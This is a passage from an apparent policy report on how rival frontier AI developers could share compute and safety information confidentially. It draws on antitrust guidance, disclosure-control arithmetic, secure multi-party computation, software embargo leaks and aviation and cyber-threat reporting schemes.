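- At least five contributors supplied data for each statistic.
- No contributor accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, by weight.
- Recipients could not work out any one contributor's figures.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC did so in July. The department argued that modern data analysis had made old and pooled data more useful to competitors than the agencies had assumed in the statements. In litigation over American chicken prices, for example, buyers alleged that poultry companies could identify their rivals in supposedly anonymous reports from a data firm.

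More recent cases support the department's caution. Mayer Brown reports that in lawsuits over pricing software, two federal appeals courts have treated whether competitors' non-public data were pooled as the decisive question. In one of these cases, described in The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court revived claims about shared software. In a proposed settlement of November 2025, the Justice Department allowed RealPage, whose software recommends rents, to train its models on landlords' private data only once the data were at least 12 months old. These cases concern prices, which courts treat more severely than most other information, but they suggest that sending data through a third party does not by itself remove the antitrust risk.

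In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000 and covered joint projects of all kinds. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, and the comment period closed in May, aicentral reports. The agencies were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI in November.

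Neither withdrawal made pooling illegal, but companies lost the assurance that the government would not challenge them if they followed the terms. The old terms are still a sensible minimum, so it is useful to test whether frontier developers could meet them.

### Working out a rival's figure from a total

Suppose five developers report last year's training compute to a third party. Their figures, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the third party gives each of them the total, 20. The scheme has a third-party manager, five contributors and data old enough to qualify, but it fails the 25% limit because the largest developer accounts for 50% of the total.

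The second-largest developer can subtract its own figure:

20 − 4 = 16

The other four used 16 in total, so the largest of them used at least 4, the average of the four, and at most 16. Outside knowledge can narrow this range. If the second-largest developer estimates from chip purchases that the three smallest used between 5 and 7 in total, it can place the largest between 9 and 11, within 10% of the true figure.

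Statistical agencies often use another test, the p-percent rule, which measures how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure. Here the second-largest could work out only that the figure is at most 16, which is 60% above the true value of 10. An agency that required a margin of at least 15% would publish the total. But the basic rule assumes that the second-largest contributor knows nothing about the smaller ones. Frontier developers watch each other closely, so the stricter 25% limit is a better guide for them.

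Admitting more companies barely helps unless they are large. Fifteen small developers with 0.1 each would raise the total to 21.5, and the largest company would still account for 47%. To bring its share down to 25%, the total would have to reach 40, so everyone else would need to use 30 instead of 10. A group of four could never get below the limit, because even four identical companies would each account for exactly 25%.

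If only two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. For example, if they report 4 and 10, the total is 14, and the developer that reported 4 can work out that the other reported 10.

Other statistics can reveal more about individual companies than a total does. An average gives the same information as the total, because every member knows how many companies contributed. The median of the five figures is 3, which is one company's exact figure without its name. The maximum is 10, which almost everyone would attribute to the correct company.

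Publishing totals repeatedly can also reveal a single developer's figure. Suppose the third party publishes cumulative compute each quarter, and the total rises from 20 to 26. If the group knows that only one developer trained anything that quarter, it knows that the developer used 6. Similarly, if the total jumps from 20 to 27 on the day a new member joins, the group knows that the new member brought 7. The third party could wait until several figures had changed before publishing again, but large runs are rare enough that this might take a long time.

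### Ranges, delay and noise

The third party could make the total less revealing by publishing it as a range, delaying its publication, or adding a random number to it. The table applies each method to the five developers.

| Method | What the group receives | What the second-largest can infer about the largest | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 20 | At most 16 | Least protection |
| Range | 15 to 25 | At most 21 | Hides growth within the range |
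| Six-month delay | 20, six months later | At most 16, for older work | Arrives too late for a warning |
| Random noise of up to 5 either way | 23, for example | At most 24 | Small changes become unreliable |

A range can hide a large change in combined compute and exaggerate a small one. A 50% rise from 16 to 24 would stay within the range of 15 to 25, while a rise from 24 to 26 would move the total into the next range.

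Delaying publication keeps the figure exact but removes much of its safety value. Company A's run ends on 31 August, so a total published six months later would appear at the end of February, when A's model would already have been on sale since October.

Noise has to be large to protect so few companies, and the third party must keep the same random number until the data change. If it published the same total every month with new noise, members could average twelve results and usually come within 1 of the true figure.

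A stricter method called differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single contributor, even by combining the result with other information. The usual technique scales the noise to the largest figure a contributor could report. If that figure is 10 and the true total is 20, a common privacy setting (ε = 1) produces noise with a standard deviation of about 14, and about one published total in fifteen would be negative. Differential privacy would make a total for five developers almost useless, though it works well for a census with thousands of similar entries.

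The best choice depends on who needs the figure. Researchers studying long-term trends can wait for an exact total. A developer preparing safety tests needs prompt notice more than precision, so a wide range published immediately would be more useful to it than an exact total published later. A group that mainly wants to know when someone approaches a danger point may need only an alert from the third party.

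### Adding figures without showing them

Ranges, delay and noise limit what recipients learn, but the third party still sees every developer's figure. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by letting several parties calculate a result from their private numbers without seeing one another's.

Suppose companies A, B and C used 3, 5 and 8 units of compute and want to learn only the total. Each splits its figure into three shares, choosing two at random and setting the third so that all three add up to its figure. They keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 203 counts as 3. Each company keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

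| Figure | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 3 | 41 | 77 | 85 | 203 | 03 |
| B's 5 | 62 | 18 | 25 | 105 | 05 |
| C's 8 | 90 | 54 | 64 | 208 | 08 |
| Subtotal announced | 93 | 49 | 74 | 216 | 16 |

A adds the three shares it holds and gets 193, so it announces 93. B announces 49 and C announces 74. These add up to 216, which gives the correct total, 16.

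B received the share 77 from A, but that share could have come from any figure between 0 and 99, depending on A's other two shares. B can learn no more about A's figure from the shares and subtotals than from the total alone. A real system would work the same way, but with much larger numbers, so that no true total could exceed the limit.

The total still reveals as much as before. B subtracts its own 5 and learns that A and C used 11 together. If B and C share their figures with each other, they can subtract both from 16 and find A's 3. If the five developers in the earlier example used this method, the second-largest would still learn that the largest used at most 16.

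Companies can use the technique to calculate something less revealing than a total, such as whether any run has passed a threshold. But if the answer is yes, every company below the threshold learns that a rival has passed it. Using the technique would not necessarily satisfy antitrust law either, because the companies have still pooled private information and can still use the answer.

### The Boston wage survey

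Employers in Boston have used the technique on a large scale. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, wanted to measure the pay gap between men and women across the area. Employers were reluctant to hand over payroll data, which could embarrass them or help someone sue them. Researchers at Boston University built a system that let employers contribute their data without showing it to anyone.

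Employers entered totals into an online form, divided by gender, ethnicity and type of job, rather than a record for each worker. In the early version, the employer's browser added a random number to every entry. The university received the disguised entries, and the council received the random numbers in encrypted form. Each added up what it had, and subtracting the council's sums from the university's gave the true totals across employers. The two organisations could have uncovered an employer's entry only by working together.

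In the 2016 round, 69 employers contributed data covering about 112,600 employees. Women earned an average of 77 cents for every dollar men earned. A year later, 114 employers contributed data covering nearly 167,000 employees, and the figure was 76 cents. The council could publish the gap without knowing what any single employer paid.

The survey is good evidence that competitors will contribute sensitive figures when the organiser cannot read them, but weaker evidence that the method would protect frontier developers. An employer that subtracts its own payroll from a total for 69 organisations learns very little about any of the others, but a developer that subtracts its own figure from a total for five can learn a great deal. Pay data from a past year also reveal less about a company's strategy than the size of its next training run does.

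Hiding the entries also made mistakes harder to catch. Nobody could look through the data afterwards for a misplaced decimal point, so the designers built checks into the form. These checks can reject impossible numbers but cannot detect a false number that is plausible. If the largest of the five developers entered 4 instead of 10, the calculation would work properly but produce a total of 14 instead of 20, and the third party could not see the false entry.

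## Leaks from staged disclosure of software flaws

Encryption can hide each company's figure from the others, but many warnings are useless unless the recipients can read them. Software companies have dealt with this problem for about 25 years. When one learns of a serious flaw in software that many companies use, it often tells its rivals in confidence, and they all stay silent until an agreed date. The record of these arrangements gives some idea of how, and how often, restricted groups leak.

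### How an embargo works

A researcher who finds a serious flaw in widely used software normally tells its developers privately. The developers write a fix and then warn a second group, such as companies that distribute the software or block attacks on it, so that they can prepare updates for their own customers. Everyone told about the flaw keeps it secret until a set date, when the developers publish the flaw and the fix together. This agreed silence is called an embargo, and informing the developers, the second group and the public in turn is a form of staged disclosure.

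Participants often label their messages using the Traffic Light Protocol, which Mulani and Whittlestone took as a model for handling training run reports. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that red limits a message to named recipients, amber to an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, and green to a trusted community, while "clear" sets no limit. The labels have no legal force, so an embargo lasts only as long as participants choose to honour it.

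Participants usually end an embargo early if the details become public, attacks begin, or someone outside the group finds the same flaw. Secrecy then does more harm than good, because attackers may know about the flaw while users still lack a fix.

Competition can also break an embargo. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* argues that rivals are on the same side during an embargo until one of them uses its early access for marketing. Hackaday relays Akamai's example of Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014. A few companies received early notice and then advertised that they were already safe, while Linux distributors were unprepared. The incentive Akamai describes is real, although Akamai sells protection against such attacks and was criticising its own competitors.

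### The Linux distributors' list

The best-documented embargo group is a private mailing list for organisations that package and distribute the Linux operating system. It has 20 members, including Red Hat, SUSE, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, several of which sell competing products. A wider list adds four distributors of related systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules.

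To join, a distributor must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in the public security community, must vouch for the applicant. Members discuss applications in public. The list admits named individuals, each with a personal encryption key, and does not send messages to shared company addresses.

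Members may use the information only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They may not tell customers or the rest of their company. They also may not release a fix without explaining it, because the fix could reveal the flaw. The embargo lasts at most 14 days, and preferably fewer than seven. When it ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix it.

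The rules set no fine for a leak, but a member that causes one must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw. It must then investigate, report exactly how far the information spread and explain how it will prevent another leak.

Openwall (2026) publishes the dates of every report to the list. The list received 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. In the first seven months of 2025 it received 44 reports, with a median embargo of 7.0 days (Openwall, 2025).

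Some reports stay private for too long. Nine of the 139 reports took more than 15 days to reach the public security list. Openwall (2023) compiled that year's statistics after a period in which nobody had done so, and found several mishandled reports that had stayed private far beyond the limit. A staged scheme therefore needs someone responsible for making sure the later stages happen.

Openwall does not count leaks, but the planned and actual disclosure dates give a rough idea of how many there were. At least five of the 139 embargoes ended about a day or more early. One Linux flaw, reported on 7 May with a five-day embargo, became public four hours later. The dates seldom show why an embargo ended early, and the cause may have been a publication elsewhere that no member was responsible for. They also would not show whether a member had secretly passed details to an attacker.

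### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of most modern processors. They needed a much longer embargo because chipmakers, operating system developers and cloud companies all had to change their products. At least seven large companies took part: Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft.

| Date | Event | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
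| 1 June 2017 | Google researchers report the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm | Nothing |
| Late October to December | Linux developers discuss and adopt a large protective change in public | Something serious may be wrong |
| 26 December | An AMD engineer writes on a public mailing list that AMD's chips do not need the change | The problem probably affects Intel |
| 2 January 2018 | The Register, a technology news site, reports a flaw in Intel's processors | The general nature of one flaw |
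| 3 January | Google, Intel and academic researchers publish | The full account |
| 9 January | Planned publication date | |

The embargo was due to last 222 days and held for 216. The secret could get out without anyone breaking a promise, because Linux developers work in public and could not add the protection without showing it. Outsiders guessed its purpose from its size, its urgency and the AMD engineer's remark. Google said it published early because of press reports and growing speculation.

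The group had also left out people who had good reason to be told. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not warned US cybersecurity officials before the flaws became public. Smaller cloud companies had to start work after their larger competitors had finished much of theirs.

### The PHP flaws, October 2026

In August 2026, the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had led "a coalition of maintainers, researchers, and security providers" for two months. The timeline comes mainly from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's review, and from Openwall's records.

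| Time (UTC) | Event | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October, 16:02 | The Linux distributors' list receives notice, with release planned for 22 October at 14:00 | Nothing |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers appear on forums and social media | Serious PHP flaws exist and fixes are coming |
| 19:30 | PHP confirms the flaws and moves the release to 21 October | The new date |
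| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a demonstration video by mistake, then deletes it | An attack can work; copies of the video circulate |
| About 23:00 | Advice sent to a few critical infrastructure providers may leak | Possibly how to reduce the risk |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly detects the first scanning tool named after the flaws | |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes versions containing the fix | The fix, which attackers can compare with the old code |
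| 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes | The official fixes |

The consultant who wrote one of the first posts had no connection to any of the organisations involved. In an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant said that a contact had heard from someone else that there was no embargo, and had passed this on. Chainguard, by contrast, knew about the embargo and deliberately released its fix early. Its chief executive said he consulted other researchers first and told the group immediately afterwards.

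The source of the leak is not publicly known. The reference numbers appeared about 23 hours after the Linux list received notice, which looks suspicious, but others already knew about the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon recorded an apparent attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, two days before the list received notice, so that attempt cannot have come from the list. The attacker may have received a leak or found the flaws independently.

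The first posts contained no technical details, but they made the original date unsafe. Ondřej Surý, who maintains PHP packages for two Linux distributions, told The Indian Express (*Who keeps the internet running*) that once people knew the flaws existed, they began using AI to search for them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the Port of Rotterdam and Japan's Finance Ministry took services offline as a precaution.

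ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported that, about three weeks later, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed. Some experts thought the threat had been overblown, because the flaws were hard to exploit in practice. Much of the damage from this leak may therefore have come from the precautions people took when they knew something was wrong but not how bad it was.

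### Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about flaws that are much harder to fix. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US "post-quantum" standards were unaffected.

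Information reached the public from several sources. On 2 December, three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Each of these facts narrows the list of possible algorithms. The statement, though vague, also caused Bitcoin's price to fall sharply.

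The two companies must have exchanged some information before writing their joint statement, but they have not said when or how much. The case is a recent example of rival developers handling a very sensitive discovery together. It is too early to judge whether the methods will stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third may be able to do the same.

### Group size, length and visible side effects

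The Linux list's dates allow a very rough estimate of how the risk of a leak grows. Its 139 embargoes add up to about 171 weeks of secrecy, and five early endings in that time is about 3% a week. Dividing this among the 24 organisations on the wider list gives roughly 0.1% per organisation per week. If organisations leak independently at that rate, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.999^(organisations × weeks)

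Company A, the hypothetical developer whose training run starts on 1 March, might reveal its plan on 1 February and release the model 35 weeks later, in early October.

| Who receives the secret | Chance of a leak in 1 week | Chance of a leak in 35 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted third party | 0.1% | 3% |
| Three rivals | 0.3% | 10% |
| 24 organisations | 2% | 57% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because members did not cause every early ending and the count leaves out quiet leaks. But under the formula, how long a secret is kept matters as much as how many organisations keep it, so three rivals keeping a secret for 35 weeks present more risk than 24 organisations keeping one for a week. A scheme could reduce the risk by giving the third party the plan in February and telling rivals only when they need to act.

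The risk rises with each new stage, however, because each brings in people who did not take part in the original agreement. The PHP secret apparently held for most of two months within the original coalition and came out as more organisations prepared for the release. Writing the restriction and its end date into every message would have helped the consultant's contacts.

A group that says nothing about a flaw can still reveal it through its actions. A contributor to the oss-sec mailing list, where Linux security specialists debated their embargo rules, pointed out that attackers can infer a fix is important if a new version is released with that fix alone and no explanation. In a companion post on the PHP flaws, Fastly made the same argument about a competitor that switched on protection across its network before the release, because anyone could send test requests to that network and see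 which ones it blocked.

AI developers would have the same difficulty if B reacted to A's confidential warning by suddenly hiring virologists.

### Why a training plan is harder to protect

A software flaw loses most of its value once users have installed the fix, so it needs to stay secret for only days or weeks. Company A's plan would stay useful to a rival until at least October, and details of an efficient training method could stay useful for years. The Linux list's low leak rate comes from secrets kept for a short time and may not apply to secrets that must be kept for months or years.

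The recipients' interests also differ. Linux distributors all want the flaw fixed, and a member gains little from knowing about it except the chance to fix it. But a rival developer could use A's plan to hurry its own launch without telling anyone else. Embargoes are therefore good evidence about whether recipients pass secrets on, but almost no evidence about whether recipients exploit them.

Rivals may also learn about a run from sources outside the scheme. An engineer who moves from A to B remembers the schedule, and chip suppliers know how much A has ordered. If each of A's 200,000 chips needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the run will draw about 300 megawatts, roughly the average use of 250,000 American homes. The local utility would need to know about that demand well in advance.

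These clues make a leak from the scheme less damaging, because rivals may already know the approximate size of A's cluster. They reveal less about the exact start date, the compute used so far or how much of the cluster is serving customers. They also make leaks harder to trace. If a newspaper reported in February that A was about to start its largest run, A might blame the reporting scheme even though the story came from a chip supplier.

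## Under-reporting in aviation and cyber-threat schemes

Two American schemes give better evidence on under-reporting than the record of software embargoes, which shows how secrets get out but not how many companies found a problem and told nobody. Pilots and other aviation workers usually send more than 10,000 confidential reports a month to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a government exchange for signs of cyberattacks, lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, although a federal law protected them from lawsuits throughout.

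### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

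The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had already tried twice to collect such reports, according to *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), which studied whether nuclear plants could copy the aviation scheme. In the late 1960s the FAA invited pilots to report near-collisions without punishment, but few did because they doubted the promise. In May 1975 it introduced a form on which it offered not to discipline people over incidents they reported within five days. Pilots were still wary, since the agency making the offer also enforced the rules they might have broken.

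The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to take over. ASRS opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of its results. NASA sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards and got replies on 108 of them.

### From the form to the public database

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how a report travels:

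1. The reporter fills in a form, on paper or online. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without the name, to whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
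5. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff also delete other details that could identify the people involved, such as company names and aircraft numbers.
6. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

In 2023, for example, NASA sent Los Angeles airport an alert about its taxiway markings. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

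The receipt can save the reporter from a penalty. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or evidence of incompetence, and came after five years without another violation. The reporter must also prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days. The FAA may still record the violation.

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who ran ASRS, distinguished two protections that people often confuse, use immunity and transactional immunity. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and reports it, and a controller separately tells the FAA. Use immunity prevents the FAA from using the pilot's report as evidence. With transactional immunity, the pilot avoids the fine or suspension even if the FAA proves the violation from the controller's account.

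As of 2021, according to the FAA, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took charge.

### Why a report count is not an accident rate

By 1997 ASRS was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA gives these later totals:

| Year | Reports | Year | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,100 | 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2015 | 92,228 | 2020 | 65,656 |
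| 2016 | 91,970 | 2021 | 85,541 |
| 2017 | 94,302 | 2022 | 95,509 |
| 2018 | 99,010 | 2023 | 106,087 |

The average for 2025 was about 11,000 a month, AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported.

These figures show that people use the system, but they cannot show how often things go wrong. Leaving aside several people reporting the same event:

reports = events × share of events that someone reports

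If pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report 20% of them, NASA receives 200 reports. If they make 800 the next year and report 30%, NASA receives 240 reports, a fifth more than before, even though pilots made a fifth fewer errors.

The share can change for reasons unrelated to safety. Airlines can now forward reports electronically from their internal schemes, so a new data link could suddenly raise the count. The count also depends on the number of flights. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, reports fell by 39%.

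People can therefore interpret either a rise or a fall in reports as good news. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports to a smaller scheme for charter operators fell, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treated the fall as a sign that safety measures were working, though the foundation planned to watch for "reporting fatigue". AIN reported that the foundation had earlier acknowledged a simpler explanation, that fewer employees were taking part.

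Measuring under-reporting requires an independent record of the same events. If radar showed 500 altitude errors in one area and 50 of them matched a report, the reporting rate would be 10%. No published study seems to have made this comparison for ASRS. It would be difficult because matching a report to a radar track requires details that NASA deletes as a precaution. Analysts are also not allowed to contact other people to check whether a report is true. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that argues for such systems, acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events.

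### Airlines compare themselves with the pool

ASRS relies mainly on reports from individuals, while airlines contribute as companies to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry started in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data as a trusted third party. Dozens of airlines send it recordings from their aircraft and safety reports from their staff. Each airline can compare its own results with the pooled ones.

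Suppose an airline has 12 unstable approaches, in which the aircraft comes in too fast or too high, for every 1,000 landings. If the pooled rate across airlines is 8, the airline learns that it has a problem it could not have discovered from its own records alone, but it does not learn any rival's rate.

Aircraft recordings also solve part of the counting problem. They capture uneventful landings as well as bad ones, so analysts can calculate the true rate of events on the recorded flights. Nobody has to decide whether an event is worth reporting, although each airline still decides whether to take part.

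That decision matters because companies have reasons to hide problems. NASA warns that an organisation running its own reporting scheme may suppress safety information that makes it look bad or helps competitors. ASIAS is good evidence that rivals will still pool sensitive data when a neutral body holds it and they get a useful comparison in return. But rivals can learn little about an airline's fares or future routes from its rate of unstable approaches, so sharing that rate is commercially much safer than sharing the size of a planned training run.

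### Legal protection for cyber-threat reports

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies much firmer legal protection than the antitrust agencies' statement of the year before. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, the protections include:

- an exemption from antitrust liability for companies that share cybersecurity information with each other
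- protection from liability for monitoring their own systems, or for disclosing personal information related to a threat
- an exemption from public records requests
- a guarantee that sharing does not give up trade secrets or legal privilege
- limits on how federal agencies may use the information

The law's future is uncertain. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down, and Congress revived it in November. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that it lapsed again at the end of January 2026, until the president signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Congress passed another short extension in September.

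That extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a free-speech provision, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported. The extension is part of a temporary funding law, and on 30 November Congress had not agreed on a plan to replace that law, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

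### Participants left while the law still protected them

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) began in 2016. Participants send machine-readable technical details of attacks and defences to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which passes them to other participants in real time and free of charge. CISA needs a company's consent before it can reveal the company's identity to other federal bodies.

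The inspector general of CISA's parent department audits the scheme. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
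| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The volume depended heavily on a few contributors. In 2022 a federal body that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing. The Record reported that the body had unspecified security concerns about transferring the data from its own system. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Those shares imply that all other contributors together supplied only about 1.5 million items.

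The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on weak recruitment. The 2015 Act directs the department to promote sharing, but FedScoop reported in 2024 that CISA had no strategy for attracting or keeping contributors. The number of participating federal agencies fell from 52 in 2020 to 18 in 2024, even though a White House memorandum had instructed them to take part.

CISA also did not always give participants the information they needed to fix vulnerabilities, according to Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022). The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information shared. A company that receives attackers' addresses without enough explanation to act on them has little reason to stay connected.

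However, the evidence about motives is limited. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all private companies. Those 10 found AIS useful, but satisfied companies may have been more willing to reply.

The 2015 Act was in force for the whole decline, so participants did not leave because they had lost their legal protection. When the Act lapsed in October 2025, the effect on sharing seems to have been limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. That is only weak evidence that companies would keep sharing without legal protection, because the lapse lasted about six weeks and they may have expected Congress to renew the law.

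Legal protection may still be necessary for some kinds of sharing. In July 2026, industry groups defended the Act by pointing to Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software flaws. In a letter quoted by Federal News Network, the groups wrote that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

### What contributors feared and received

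| | ASRS | ASIAS | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Mostly individuals | Airlines | Companies and public bodies |
| What they fear | Discipline and lawsuits | Enforcement, bad publicity and help to rivals | Lawsuits, exposed secrets and insecure transfer |
| What they gain | Relief from some penalties | A comparison with other airlines | Warnings from other participants, and legal protection |
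| What comes back | A receipt, a newsletter and published lessons | Their own results beside the pooled ones | Many technical details, not always usable |

Pilots have a personal reason to report quickly, because proof of filing could save their licence. A company in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) gets the same warnings whether it contributes a million items or none, so it can save money by contributing nothing.

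ASRS also works hard to show reporters that somebody has read their reports. According to Reynard, each reporter in the 1990s received an envelope containing the stamped strip, a letter of thanks, the latest newsletter and two blank forms for future reports. Some envelopes also included a personal note from the analyst.

### Separating four features

Designers of reporting schemes often treat confidentiality, immunity, a neutral recipient and useful feedback as one package. Confidentiality limits who learns the reporter's identity, and immunity restricts what anyone can do to the reporter afterwards. A neutral recipient has no power or motive to use a report against its sender, and useful feedback gives people a reason to report again.

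| Scheme | Confidentiality | Immunity | Neutral recipient | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's scheme, 1975 | Promised | Limited | No | Unclear | Pilots reluctant |
| ASRS, from 1976 | Strong | Limited | Yes | Strong | Long-term growth |
| AIS, 2020–2024 | Partial | Strong | Partly, since CISA is a government agency but not mainly a regulator | Uneven | Two-thirds of participants lost |

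The change from the FAA to NASA comes closest to isolating one feature. The FAA offered anonymity and limited immunity both before and after, so the neutral recipient is the best explanation for the improvement. However, NASA also brought in an advisory committee drawn from the whole industry, which may also have contributed. A neutral recipient also makes a promise of confidentiality more believable, so the comparison cannot fully separate those two features. The histories give no report count for the FAA's 1975 scheme, so nobody can calculate the size of the effect.

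The best evidence on immunity comes from July 1979, when the FAA narrowed its waiver of penalties. Reporting did not collapse. Finlayson and Ims counted more than 32,000 reports by about January 1983, or roughly 400 a month since the start, compared with nearly 490 a month in the scheme's first quarter. Those averages could hide a moderate fall after 1979, but the volume later grew enormously under the narrower terms. Reynard, who ran ASRS, thought a scheme might succeed without the waiver but not without a promise to keep reports out of enforcement, although nobody has tested this. The AIS experience suggests that even strong immunity is not enough on its own to keep contributors.

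The evidence that a lack of feedback reduces reporting is suggestive at most. Reynard believed that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results, and AIS's troubles fit that view. But AIS also had poor recruitment and technical problems, and it lost its largest contributor over security concerns.

The effect of confidentiality alone is the hardest to measure because all three schemes promised some confidentiality. The aviation record supports the narrower conclusion that people withhold information when they do not believe the promise.

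### From pilots to frontier developers

Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because many others could have written the same report. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports. There are too few frontier developers for removing names to give them the same protection.

Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System can find a common cause by combining many reports that look trivial individually. Frontier developers may have only a handful of serious training incidents a year, so a third party collecting their reports would have to learn from each one separately. It would also depend on every developer continuing to report. Automated Indicator Sharing, the US cyber-threat scheme, lost most of its volume when one contributor left, and a group of five developers could lose reports on its largest training runs in the same way.

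ASRS rewards people with relief from penalties, which is valuable to a pilot who fears losing a licence. Such relief would do little for a developer whose main worry is that a rival will copy its methods or launch first. Giving developers useful information in return for their reports, as ASIAS does for airlines, might do more, though data from four or five developers would allow a poorer comparison than data from dozens of airlines.

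The closest match to aviation would be a channel for individual engineers to report safety incidents, such as the faulty network filter at OpenAI. Several people could describe the same event, and their employer could not edit what they sent. But engineers may fear being fired more than they fear a regulator, so they would need protection from their employer as well as a government waiver.

Aviation-style confidential reporting suits incidents better than planned training runs. Pilots report something that has already happened, under a 10-day deadline, knowing that radar or a controller may reveal it anyway. A developer planning a run has usually broken no rule, so a regulator has no penalty to waive in return for a report. By staying silent, the developer keeps its commercial advantage and, unless a law requires notice, risks no penalty.

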